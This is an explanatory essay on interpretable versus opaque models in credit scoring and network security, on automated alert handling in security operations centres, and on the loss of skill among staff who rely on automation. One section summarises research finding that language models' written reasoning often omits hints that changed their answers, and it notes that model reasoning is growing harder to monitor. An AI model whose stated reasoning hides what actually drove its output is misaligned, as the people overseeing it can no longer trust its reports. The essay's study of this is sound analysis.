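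There are reasons to be a little cautious about this result. Rudin warns that researchers tend to tune rival methods poorly, and the warning applies to her own team's comparison. About half the people in the data defaulted, so random guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, and no method scored far above 74. In data this noisy, a complex model may find few patterns that a simple one misses.

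An IBM team went further with a model that consisted of only two rules with three conditions each, as Arya and colleagues describe. It was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 74 per cent for the best model of any kind. The entry took first place in the contest's empirical evaluation, in which data scientists saw each entry's explanations and had to predict what its model would do, a different task from catching its mistakes.

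On 10,000 applications, a simpler model that is two percentage points less accurate makes 200 more wrong predictions. At the invented bank's figures, these mistakes would cost 120,000 if they were all refusals of good borrowers, and 1.08 million if they were all loans to defaulters. An accuracy figure counts both kinds of mistake equally, so the bank would have to check which kind the simpler model adds to judge whether the difference matters.

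More recent comparisons on tabular data mostly find small performance gaps between readable and opaque models, with exceptions. In *XNNTab* (2025), XGBoost beat the best readable model on six of seven datasets. On a 100-point scale, one gap was under half a point, four were roughly one to two points, and the largest was more than six. Plain logistic regression, the statistical method behind many scorecards, did far worse than XGBoost on three of the datasets. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared methods on health survey data, which has the same tabular form as loan records, with 88,413 people in the test set. A readable model scored 0.8430 and the opaque CatBoost 0.8439, well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance.

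Both the FICO entry and the health-survey model belong to a family called additive models. They predict from a sum with one curve for each input, and often one surface for each of certain pairs:

score = *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(time in job) + … + *g*(debt, time in job) + …

A reader can plot each part and see what it adds. In the worked loan, a pair term could show the extra risk from combining high debt with a short time in a job, which the attribution method had split between the two. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) report that their additive model ranked in the top third of about thirty methods on a large benchmark, and that it had an advantage over a strong opaque method when the test data differed from the training data. That advantage would interest a bank that plans to lend in a new region, though the finding comes from one team testing its own model.

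Some of these models may not be readable in practice. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the curves and surfaces learned by popular additive methods are so jagged that a practitioner can't interpret them or compare them with what experts know. A model can also have a great many surfaces, since each one covers a pair of facts and 23 facts form 253 possible pairs. Koike forces each surface into a simple shape, and reports accuracy comparable to additive models without pairs and close to that of additive models with them. Accuracy still depends on how many parts a person is willing to inspect. So there is a trade-off between accuracy and readability, but much of it is between models that are readable in principle and models that a busy loan officer would actually read.

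A bank that wants a readable model has to try several methods, because it can't know in advance which will suit its data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, where a model sorts cases into groups such as "will repay" and "will default". Rudin proposed two rules that would push banks to make these comparisons. The stronger would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable one exists. The weaker would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to publish how well readable methods did on the same task. The recent results support the weaker rule, because the accuracy lost by using a readable model varies so much from one dataset to another.

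### Decision trees that exposed security models

In network security, the columns of data often have no obvious meaning. A program that inspects traffic may receive hundreds of raw bytes per connection. In *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, an editorial from January 2025, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues note that even experts cannot agree on which features to use. They agree with much of Rudin's argument but think this difficulty is a reason not to restrict the choice of model from the start. They propose training the opaque model and then extracting a readable one from it for inspection.

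Several of the same researchers had built a tool for this, described in *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022). The tool trains a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, to imitate the decisions of an opaque model, then cuts away all but the branches that handle most of the traffic. A security expert reads what remains.

One published neural network distinguished traffic that passes through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic with almost perfect accuracy. The tree extracted from it used only three bytes and still matched every decision the network made on the test cases. When Jacobs and colleagues looked up those bytes, they found that most of the VPN recordings lacked a header that the other recordings had, which shifted the position of everything after it. At the position the tree checked first, a VPN recording usually held a code for the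 type of internet traffic, while the others held part of the hardware address of the computer that made the recording. The network had apparently learned to recognise how the recordings were made, and little or nothing about VPNs.

The researchers then altered those three bytes so that the network would get every VPN case wrong if it worked as the tree did. The network's accuracy did not change. It had other similar shortcuts, and its accuracy fell to about that of random guessing only when the researchers scrambled the first 128 bytes. This supports both sides of the dispute. As Rudin would predict, an explanation that agreed with the model on every test case was wrong about how the model worked. Yet that explanation led the researchers to a serious fault that the accuracy figures had hidden. Rudin gives a similar example, a medical network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays,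 and she grants that even an explained model would have revealed the problem.

Another model detected Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back private data from its memory. In the training data, the attackers had never closed their connections between requests. When the team generated 1,000 new attacks that did close the connection, the model missed all of them. The full extracted tree had 899 nodes, far too many to follow, but the trimmed version was enough to find the fault. This is a practical example of Yampolskiy's choice between a complete account and a usable one.

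Willinger and colleagues report that nine models from eight published papers all had faults of this kind, and they trace every case to the training data. They chose the papers informally, their editorial was not peer reviewed, and the models came from research rather than commercial products. A readable model trained on the same recordings might well have learned the same shortcuts, although an engineer could have spotted them by reading it. Jacobs and colleagues also make clear that if an expert using their method finds a shortcut, the model is unsafe to rely on, but finding none does not prove the model sound.

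### When the model writes its own reasons

Nobody has a readable equivalent of the language models that now investigate alerts and draft reports. Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data, and no existing set of points or rules can read a log, choose the next search and write up the result. For images, she describes networks that classify a bird by comparing its parts with stored examples, such as a typical sparrow's head, and perform about as well as ordinary networks. That method needs an agreed idea of how people justify an answer by pointing at parts of a picture, and no comparable scheme exists for an agent's work across many tools and documents.

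A language model, unlike a credit model, can write out its reasoning in plain English, but this seemingly readable account can leave out the fact that decided the answer. The model produces the text one piece at a time, and the written steps influence what comes next, but the calculations behind each piece do not appear in the text. Training typically rewards correct answers and text that people find convincing, and neither reward requires the text to name everything that affected the answer.

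The main measurement from 2025 is in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a paper from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Researchers gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favours one option. Where the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of those cases, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39 per cent. Both models are now old. A model can also use a hint easily without writing anything down, so its reasoning may be more complete on a task it can solve only by working through it. Even so, someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

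Newer models still pose this difficulty. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. Monitoring means reading the reasoning for signs of trouble, and it can get harder even if everything the model writes is true. For a SOC that supervises an agent by reading its written steps, the practical effect is much the same as if some of those steps were untrue.

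People do not reliably explain their own decisions either. Yampolskiy cites experiments in which patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated made up explanations for what they had done. A loan officer may sincerely give a reason that played no part in her decision. But a bank can see how she handles other applicants over the years, and she decides on far fewer of them than a model does.

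The hint experiment is a counterfactual test, and a SOC can run its own. After a false alarm like the university agent's, an analyst who suspects that the linked page about malware misled the agent could delete the link and run the agent again. It is better to do this several times, since the same model can give different answers to the same input. If the verdict changes, the link influenced it, whatever reason the draft report gave. This takes time and only tests influences that somebody already suspects.

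### Where each proposal still applies

For loans and similar decisions made from a table of facts, the evidence supports Rudin enough that a bank should have to show what it gains from using an opaque model. If the gain is real, counterfactuals that the bank has checked can give applicants accurate information to act on, and auditors can use decision trees extracted from the model to look for faults. Attribution lists are less useful for either purpose.

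An organisation that uses an agent can sometimes keep the final choice out of the language model. The agent could collect the facts about the accounts laptop, such as which address it contacted, whether that address is on the list of malicious servers and whether a suspicious program ran. A short fixed rule would then decide whether to isolate the laptop. An analyst can read the rule and check each fact against the logs. The agent may still invent a fact, as the university's agent did with a web address, but a search of the logs can expose that, whereas no search can establish whether the reasoning an agent writes out actually produced its verdict. However, the rule can use only the facts that somebody thought to include, and organisations often buy agents to deal with cases that nobody foresaw.

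## The case for judging automation by its results and speed

An organisation that buys an agent to handle unforeseen cases may care only about how often the agent is right and how fast it works, not whether anyone can read its rules. Defenders of this view think organisations should test automation the way researchers test drugs, and drop human approval wherever it makes the results worse.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

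Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than fifty years, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019 Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, used cases like these to argue that doctors may rely on software nobody can explain if careful tests show it works.

He starts by contrasting medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know nearly all the causes that matter. Doctors know much less about the causes at work in their field, and plausible explanations have often misled them. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed as much tissue as they could, on the theory that this would stop the disease returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent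 disease, but in one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene developed more of it and died at a higher rate. In medicine, then, a trial that measures what happens to patients is better evidence than an explanation of why a treatment should work. If an opaque program finds more tumours than a readable one, choosing the readable one means missing tumours, and that choice has to be justified by some other benefit to patients.

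Much of what doctors do is opaque as well. A doctor who adjusts a dose for an elderly patient with two other illnesses is often going beyond what any trial has tested, and may be unable to explain the decision. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, 2025) point out that experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements, yet people rely on experts anyway. London (*Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*) adds that professionals routinely overrate their own judgement and underrate statistical methods. Software is also easier to test, since a hospital can run the same thousand scans through two versions of a program and count the mistakes. But software repeats its mistakes, so a single lending model can misjudge every applicant of a certain kind until somebody notices, whereas ten loan officers will misjudge different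 applicants.

One well-known case seems to count against London's view. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than average. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The researchers preferred a less accurate but readable model, because they could correct the weight it gave to asthma. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under normal care, and would go wrong only if a hospital used it for a different question, such as who can safely go without intensive care. He proposes stating which question the data can answer, testing the software on that question and forbidding other uses. That requires people to understand the system's purpose and limits, but not how it works. However, somebody still had to notice the odd result for asthma, and reading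 a model is one way to do that.

London's conditions require developers to test medical software on several datasets, look for the circumstances in which it fails, and compare it with existing care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals should then keep auditing it. Few organisations test a lending model or a security agent this thoroughly before they rely on it.

His argument also fits lending better than security. Nobody has a complete theory of why people default, so banks have to rely on statistics. Computers are more like bridges, since people designed them and an analyst can often find out exactly why a laptop contacted a certain address. When analysts can find the cause, the fact that doctors manage without knowing causes is a weaker excuse for not looking.

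### What people want an explanation for

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether interpretability should be a requirement at all. According to the summary in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), she objects that the term is too vague to be a requirement. Calling a system interpretable means roughly that people can understand it, which leaves open what understanding an algorithm involves and what exactly people should understand. She also argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, which they should pursue directly because there may be other ways to reach them.

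Hatherley and colleagues list three problems that Krishnan identifies for people who can't follow a system's reasoning. They may have no justification for accepting its output, they may fail to detect discrimination, and they may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with it. A bank could try to deal with each of these without opening its model:

- **Justification.** The bank keeps a record of how often applicants with a given score repaid.
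- **Discrimination.** An auditor compares refusals and repayments across groups of applicants.
- **Disagreement.** When the loan officer and the model differ, the bank follows whichever has been right more often.

The rule for disagreements is the hardest to apply. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that whether the model or the human is more reliable can depend on the group of cases. Suppose the model judges 90 per cent of all applicants correctly and the officer 85 per cent, but for seasonal workers the model's accuracy drops to 70 per cent while the officer's stays at 85. The bank should follow the model in general but the officer on seasonal workers. It will discover this only if someone thinks to count seasonal workers separately, and the person most likely to do so is someone who knows how they earn their money. Hatherley also notes that claims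 of software outperforming human experts have usually proved exaggerated or misleading on closer scrutiny.

A rule avoids Krishnan's charge of vagueness if it specifies the kind of understanding it requires. The bank's substitutes for an explanation also depend on people who understand the task well enough to choose the right comparisons.

### Minutes to respond and thousands of alerts

Supporters of automation in security argue that waiting for a person can itself cause harm, whereas medicine usually has time to run a trial and let a doctor decide. Executives from three large companies made this case at the RSAC security conference in March 2026, as IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports. Francis deSouza, who runs security products at Google Cloud, called a human in the loop "just too slow" for many defences when AI agents are attacking. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head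 of security, said her company relies least on controls that depend on human behaviour and prefers automated ones whose performance it can prove over time. She didn't expect human approval to last in large-scale operations. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's head of security, said his company had already removed people from some responses where confidence is high. DeSouza has a commercial interest in this argument because he sells security products, while Smith and Khalfan are responsible for defending their own companies.

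Data on how fast intruders move support this case. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) puts the average "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to others on the network, at 29 minutes for criminal groups in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the thieves began copying data out within four minutes. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) also found that the median time between one group breaking in and handing access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's malware or a connection for it during the break-in.

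At these speeds, software can be worth using even if it is often wrong. Suppose isolating an innocent laptop costs 100 in lost work, while an attack that spreads costs 100,000. If the chance of an attack is *p*, isolating costs 100 × (1 − *p*) on average and waiting costs 100,000 × *p*, so isolating is cheaper whenever *p* is above about one in a thousand. An analyst might need half an hour to find out whether the alert is real, and by then the intruder may have moved to other machines, so the software should act before anyone has an explanation for the alert.

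The volume of alerts is a separate argument. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a paper sponsored by a security vendor, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts working eight-hour shifts to spend ten minutes on each alert. The training institute's annual survey of security staff, *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), gives ten people as the usual size of a SOC team. If all ten worked the same day and did nothing else, they could cover 480 alerts, or about 11 per cent.

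Organisations already leave many alerts uninvestigated. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) describes a survey in which the average organisation had 4,330 alerts a day and seven people to handle them, and investigated 37 per cent. Each person therefore investigated about 229 alerts a day, at roughly two minutes each, so many of these investigations must have been little more than a glance. Nobody investigated the other 63 per cent, so a machine's judgement on those alerts would not have replaced a person's.

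But not every SOC is in this position. A company that sells AI for alert handling commissioned that survey, and a rival's figures are very different. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), the median organisation received about 100 alerts a day and the median investigation took about 45 minutes. On those figures, nine or ten analysts could investigate every alert. An organisation should count its own alerts before it decides that people can't keep up.

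Speed and volume also justify automating different decisions. The need for speed justifies letting software isolate a machine or block an address without waiting for a person. It doesn't justify letting software close an alert as harmless, because closing an alert doesn't stop an attacker. The reason to close alerts automatically is their volume, and people can usually check a sample of the closed alerts later.

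Other security professionals were more cautious. Erez Yalon of Checkmarx told IT Brew that many organisations' security practices aren't mature enough for them to take on more staff, let alone hand control to AI. David Boda of the Nationwide Building Society wouldn't let an AI agent lead his defences today, though he thinks it is his job to make that possible later. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79 per cent of the 444 respondents used AI or machine learning, but only 36 per cent had made it part of a defined workflow. A team that uses AI informally probably keeps no record of how well the AI performs, and so can't judge it by results. Crowley worries that AI will perform badly without anyone knowing.

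### What an agreement score can prove

In IT Brew, Randall Degges of the software-security company Snyk proposed a test for when to remove the person from an automated decision. The organisation logs every decision the AI makes, asks people whether they would have decided the same way, and calculates how often people agree with the AI. Degges said engineers become confident about removing the person as the figure approaches 100 per cent.

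The test takes few resources to run and is much better than trusting a vendor's claims. But at 10,000 decisions a day, even 99.5 per cent agreement leaves 50 disagreements a day, or more than 18,000 a year. The score doesn't show who was right in those cases or how much they mattered.

Real attacks are rare, which makes the score look better than it should. CrowdStrike's threat hunters receive more than 14 million possible signs of attack a day and send customers about 36,000 warnings a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* (2026). That is roughly one warning for every 140,000 signs. Imagine a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are real attacks, and reviewers who judge every alert correctly:

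| What the software does | Attacks missed | Harmless alerts escalated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every alert | 20 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Escalates every attack and 50 harmless alerts | 0 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Escalates 5 attacks and 35 harmless alerts | 15 | 35 | 99.5% |

The program that does nothing gets the highest score. The other two programs tie, although one catches every attack and the other misses three-quarters of them. A useful test would report missed attacks separately from false alarms.

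Reviewers also make mistakes. If they see the machine's answer before giving their own, automation bias will push the machine's score up, so they should judge the cases without seeing it. It also helps to measure how often two analysts agree when neither can see the machine's answer. If they agree on only 95 per cent of cases, but each agrees with the machine on 99.5 per cent when they can see its answer, they may well be copying it.

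Even a perfect record is weak evidence of a low error rate unless it covers many decisions. Suppose an organisation wants to be 95 per cent confident that its software makes fewer than one mistake in 10,000 decisions. If the true rate were exactly one in 10,000, the chance of *n* correct decisions in a row would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 30,000. The organisation therefore needs to review about 30,000 decisions without finding an error, or about 47,000 in total if it finds one. At ten minutes each, 30,000 reviews would take 625 eight-hour shifts, more than two years' work for one person.

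That limit covers mistakes on all alerts together. To show that the software misses fewer than one *attack* in 10,000, the organisation would need 30,000 real attacks, and the software would have to catch them all. At 20 attacks a day, that would take about four years.

The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the ones in the test. Hatherley notes that they may not if record-keeping software changes, a different population arrives, or people behave differently after a news story. A lending model tested in good years may fail in a recession. Updates with new training data can also make a model less accurate overall or for some groups, and even the order of the data can change the result. Strictly speaking, the 30,000 cases are evidence about only one version of the software, so the count has to start again when the supplier replaces it.

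In security, attackers deliberately change the cases that the software has to handle. An intruder who discovers that the software always closes alerts about a certain backup tool will use that tool. The software may have made one mistake in 10,000 during the test, but it will now repeat that mistake in every attack that uses the tool. Diseases can also adapt, as bacteria do to antibiotics, but they don't deliberately exploit gaps in a hospital's procedures.

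### Mistakes that leave no record

Judging automation by its results also requires knowing the results, and some of the most important ones never reach the organisation's records. If software wrongly isolates a laptop, the owner complains within minutes, but there is no visible sign when it wrongly closes an alert about an intruder.

Mandiant, the Google company that investigates break-ins, found that organisations first detected the attack themselves in 52 per cent of its 2025 cases. Outsiders told them in 34 per cent of cases, and the attackers did in the other 14 per cent. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. During that time, the software's record would have shown no failure. These cases also exclude intrusions that nobody has found yet.

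Common performance measures don't help much. Crowley reports that the number of incidents handled has been the most common SOC metric for ten years. A SOC whose software misses intruders will handle fewer incidents, so by this measure attacks could appear to be declining.

Lending records have a similar gap. The bank records a loss when a borrower defaults, but only a refusal when it turns away someone who would have repaid. Suppose the model gives 1,000 applicants a 13 per cent chance of default and the bank refuses them all. Even if the model is right, about 870 of them would have repaid. If their true risk is only 5 per cent, the bank would have made an average profit of 300 on each loan (0.95 × 600 − 0.05 × 5,400), or 300,000 in total. Its accounts don't show this missed profit. The refused applicants are also missing from the repayment records the bank uses to refit the model, so the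 mistake can continue for years.

The bank can get the missing information by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. With 200 such loans, it should see about 26 defaults if the model's predicted default rate of 13 per cent is right, and about 10 if the true rate is 5 per cent. If the model is right, the experiment costs about 36,000. This is the closest a bank can get to the trials London wants.

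A SOC can't run the same experiment, because it would have to leave suspected intruders alone to see what they do. It can re-examine a random sample of closed alerts, but rare misses are hard to find that way. If there are five missed attacks among 10,000 closed alerts each day, an analyst who spends a whole shift rechecking 50 alerts has about a 2.5 per cent chance of finding one, and would take 40 days on average to find the first. Staging harmless attacks and counting how many the software catches is quicker, but it only tests for attacks somebody thought to stage.

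### Letting software do only what people can undo

Supporters of automation can accept all this and reply that software should act alone only where its mistakes do little harm. Sasha Slankamenac takes a similar position in IT-Online. His rule lets an agent isolate one laptop but requires approval for steps that are harder to reverse. He thinks managers should decide which business processes can tolerate immediate action and accept that perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the actions will be mistakes that staff reverse by hand. At that rate, software that isolates 200 laptops a month would wrongly disconnect two to four people, which most companies could manage.

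This is the best answer to the problem of proof, because the organisation no longer needs evidence of one error in 10,000. It still needs people who know what each machine does for the business. Isolating a clerk's laptop is easy to undo, but on the last day of the month the same command could stop a payroll server from paying thousands of people, and reconnecting the server won't pay them on time. Isolating 5,000 laptops at once would shut down the company, even though staff could reverse each action. Enriquez's *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (2026) examines how attackers could manipulate automated responses to disrupt a business, and calls for limits built into the system. One such limit would be a cap on how many machines the software can isolate in an hour without approval.

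Someone also has to recognise which actions were mistakes. If the software disconnects an employee's laptop, the employee will ask to have it reconnected, but so might an intruder who has taken over the employee's account. The analyst who decides whether to reconnect it needs to know why the software acted and what normal activity on that laptop looks like.

Doing nothing can be harder to undo than acting. An analyst can reopen a closed alert, but that won't undo the theft if an intruder has copied the customer database in the meantime. A refused borrower can reapply, but the house she wanted may have been sold. To sort decisions by whether people can undo them, an organisation has to understand the consequences of each decision, including a decision not to act.

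### Using other models as reviewers

Another reply is to have a second model check the first, since it can read every alert without getting tired. If the first model misses one attack in 100, and the second independently misses one in 100, both will miss only one in 10,000.

The benefit of adding a second model depends on whether the two miss attacks independently. The chance that both miss an attack is the first model's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate *on the attacks the first one missed*. Those attacks are probably harder than average, and two models trained on similar data may miss the same kinds of attacks. If the first model misses one attack in 100 and the second misses half of those, the pair misses one in 200, half as many as the first model alone. Similarly, if two servers send no logs, even a hundred reviewers working from the logs will all miss what happens there.

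To find out how much the models' mistakes overlap, the SOC needs a collection of attacks that at least one model missed, but missed attacks tend to leave no record. Staff must also know what information the models share and decide how to settle disagreements between them. A person who settles them needs to understand the task, while using a third model raises the same questions about that model.

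*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* accepts that a second machine is sometimes the right overseer, but argues that people can respond to features of a situation that nobody can write down as rules. If developers could write them down, they would probably have built them into the system already. This argument is weaker for systems that learn from examples, which can pick up patterns nobody has written down. People can also find out information that no model has been given. An analyst who is unsure about the accounts laptop can phone the clerk and ask what she was doing.

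## Does automation reduce what staff understand?

An analyst who phones a clerk about her laptop has to know what to ask and how to recognize a harmless answer. Few researchers have measured whether people keep that kind of knowledge after years of working with software. The fullest account of lost knowledge comes from a company whose accountants had to work without a program they had relied on for years.

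### The company that switched off its software

Fixed assets are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. Accountants spread the cost of each one over several years, which they call depreciation. In Finland, a company can record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and deduct a different amount for tax. If it writes off 20,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts this year but deducts only 15,000 for tax, the other 5,000 is left to deduct in a later year, and someone has to keep track of it. The official guidance gives little practical help with this, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

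Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a company that bought software for this job in 2008. The accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method. The software did the calculations, kept up with changes in the law and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. It also drafted answers to questions that tax officials were likely to ask, and an accountant called Mary (a pseudonym) pasted these into her replies. A built-in function explained the calculations, but staff rarely opened it. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports, yet they largely stopped checking them. Staff recalled no errors by the software.

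Managers withdrew it in 2015 because they wanted one accounting system for the whole company, not because of the software's performance. The new system had no functions for fixed assets. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same company, reports that the accountants asked for certain features in the new system but could not list everything they needed, because they didn't know everything the old software did.

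Among other tasks, the old software had allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. After the switch, nobody did this. Months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The company had to call in consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the missing sums and corrected the reports. When the head of the department asked an accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant could only answer that they came from the software's report. The one employee responsible for keeping the others up to date with the rules had left soon after the decision to withdraw the software.

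The accountants taught themselves the work again. They studied tax law and the old software's manual, looked up past clients' records in the old software, and rebuilt its calculations in spreadsheets. Managers made training compulsory and had staff write manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, skills were clearly improving. One accountant who had handled fixed assets on the side now spent most of her time on them, which she disliked. Her manager saw some benefit in having to understand the work again, but he said profit margins in outsourced accounting were so thin that "automation is the way to go".

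### How reliable software weakened the accountants

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with four feedback loops:

- **Practice.** Accountants work through the depreciation themselves, become better at it and find it less of a burden.
- **Reliance.** They hand the work to software, and the burden falls at once without any gain in skill.
- **Individual erosion.** People who rely on the software assume that all is well. They stop following what it does, keeping up with the law and checking its reports. As their skill falls, the task becomes harder for them, so they rely on the software even more.
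- **Organisational erosion.** The software saves time and causes no visible trouble, so managers see no reason to enforce training. Staff then pay even less attention to the task.

Practice and reliance on automation both relieve the burden, but reliance works immediately while practice takes months. The researchers compare reliance to drinking coffee instead of sleeping better. Coffee helps today but removes the pressure to deal with the cause of the tiredness.

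Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think the explanation function made the accountants *more* willing to rely on the software, because they knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one. The supplier's training and customer support gave similar reassurance. If this is right, a bank that gives its loan officers explanations of a model's scores should also check whether the officers read them.

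The loops are a plausible reconstruction, but the diagram contains no quantities, so it can't show how quickly skill falls or how much training would stop the decline.

### How much one company can prove

The two papers describe the company differently. The 2018 paper calls it an IT service company that had used the software for over a decade, while the 2023 paper calls it an accounting firm that had used it for seven years. Both describe a company with almost 1,000 employees that works in digital services and financial processes, so either label could fit. The difference in duration matters more because it affects any estimate of how fast the skills faded.

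The papers also differ on whether all the staff had skills to lose. According to the 2018 paper, one accountant had never managed fixed assets before the software arrived, so she never had the manual skills. The 2023 paper attributes a nearly identical remark of hers to "Amy" and describes her as experienced in standard cases but not in the finer points. She can still be an example of skill erosion under that paper's definition, which includes skills that never develop. But an employer needs to distinguish lost skills from those that never developed. Sue, who had fifteen years at the company and extensive experience of the task, needed to recover knowledge, whereas Amy needed someone to teach her much of it for the first time.

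Most of the evidence comes from people's memories. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people, but only four employees had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived or while they were using it. The accountants also wanted the automation back, which gave them a reason to stress how hard the work was without it. Tax rules had changed in the meantime, so an accountant returning from a long break would have fallen behind even without having used any software. The missing allocations are stronger evidence because they caused balance sheet errors that outsiders noticed.

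The case shows that a company can lose essential knowledge without anyone noticing, even while its software works perfectly. It doesn't show how often this happens. The 2018 paper cites one study that found no loss of skill among users of business-planning software, and another in which staff lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the system. It also cites several studies of auditors whose knowledge declined after long use of decision software.

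### Pilots who could fly but lost their place

Experiments can test people directly instead of relying on what they remember. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. They varied how much the program did and then made it fail. People who had been passive understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. People who had kept more control were less affected. The passive participants had lost track of what was happening, like Bainbridge's plant operators who had to respond to an alarm without knowing the plant's current state. A slow loss of skill can't explain the effect, because it appeared during the experiment.

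In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognising an instrument failure. Pilots who said they stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying tended to do better on these tasks.

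Sixteen pilots are a small sample, and the link with engagement relies on self-reports. The link may also exist because better pilots follow the flight more closely. Bainbridge had expected physical control to fade with disuse, but these pilots had mostly kept it. The results do support her concern about the knowledge people need to diagnose a fault. They also resemble the accounting case, where a spreadsheet could do the arithmetic but staff had trouble knowing what had to be done.

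### What programmers learn with an assistant

Someone who starts work after the automation is in place may never acquire the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior programmers who knew the programming language Python but had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code. Half could use an AI assistant and half wrote the code by hand. They all then took a quiz without AI.

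According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the hand-coding group 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is the skill people need most when they supervise AI-written code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The gap in quiz scores is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment on learning, but the two groups' scores still overlap a lot. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI user would outscore a randomly chosen hand coder about three times in ten.

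Part of the overlap may come from how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns, three of which preserved learning:

- asking the assistant only about concepts and writing the code oneself;
- asking for explanations along with the code;
- having the assistant write the code, then questioning it until one understood the result.

Participants who handed over the whole task worked somewhat faster but learned less about the library. But participants chose how to work, and only a few fell into each pattern. People who ask for explanations may be keener learners anyway, so researchers would have to assign people to working methods at random to find out whether asking for explanations helps.

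In the blog post *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the paper proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers have assumed. It doesn't prove that AI makes people slower, since the AI group was slightly faster. The quiz came straight after a short task, so it measured the first stage of learning. After a month with Trio, the AI users might have caught up or fallen further behind. SICPers' *Opinionated Read* notes that both of the paper's authors have links to Anthropic. The company sells AI coding tools, so the finding at least goes against its commercial interest.

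*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that other controlled experiments have found much the same. AI often improves the work people do with it, but their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on how they use it. Nobody has the data to tell whether learning is declining across the economy, so the paper does not claim that it is. Employers' systems record how much people produce with AI but not what they could do without it, and experiments that test unaided ability involve far fewer people.

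### Doctors who search for polyps with software

Hospitals have better data because they record what doctors find. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and detection software can draw a box on the screen around a possible polyp. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They counted only colonoscopies done *without* it, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648).

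That means doctors found adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred, and a drop of this size would rarely occur by chance alone. But the study compared two periods rather than two randomly chosen groups of doctors, so patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may already have been falling. Data from similar centres without the software would have shown whether detection also fell there. The review searched for studies of how well clinicians perform unaided after using AI, and found direct evidence only in this one.

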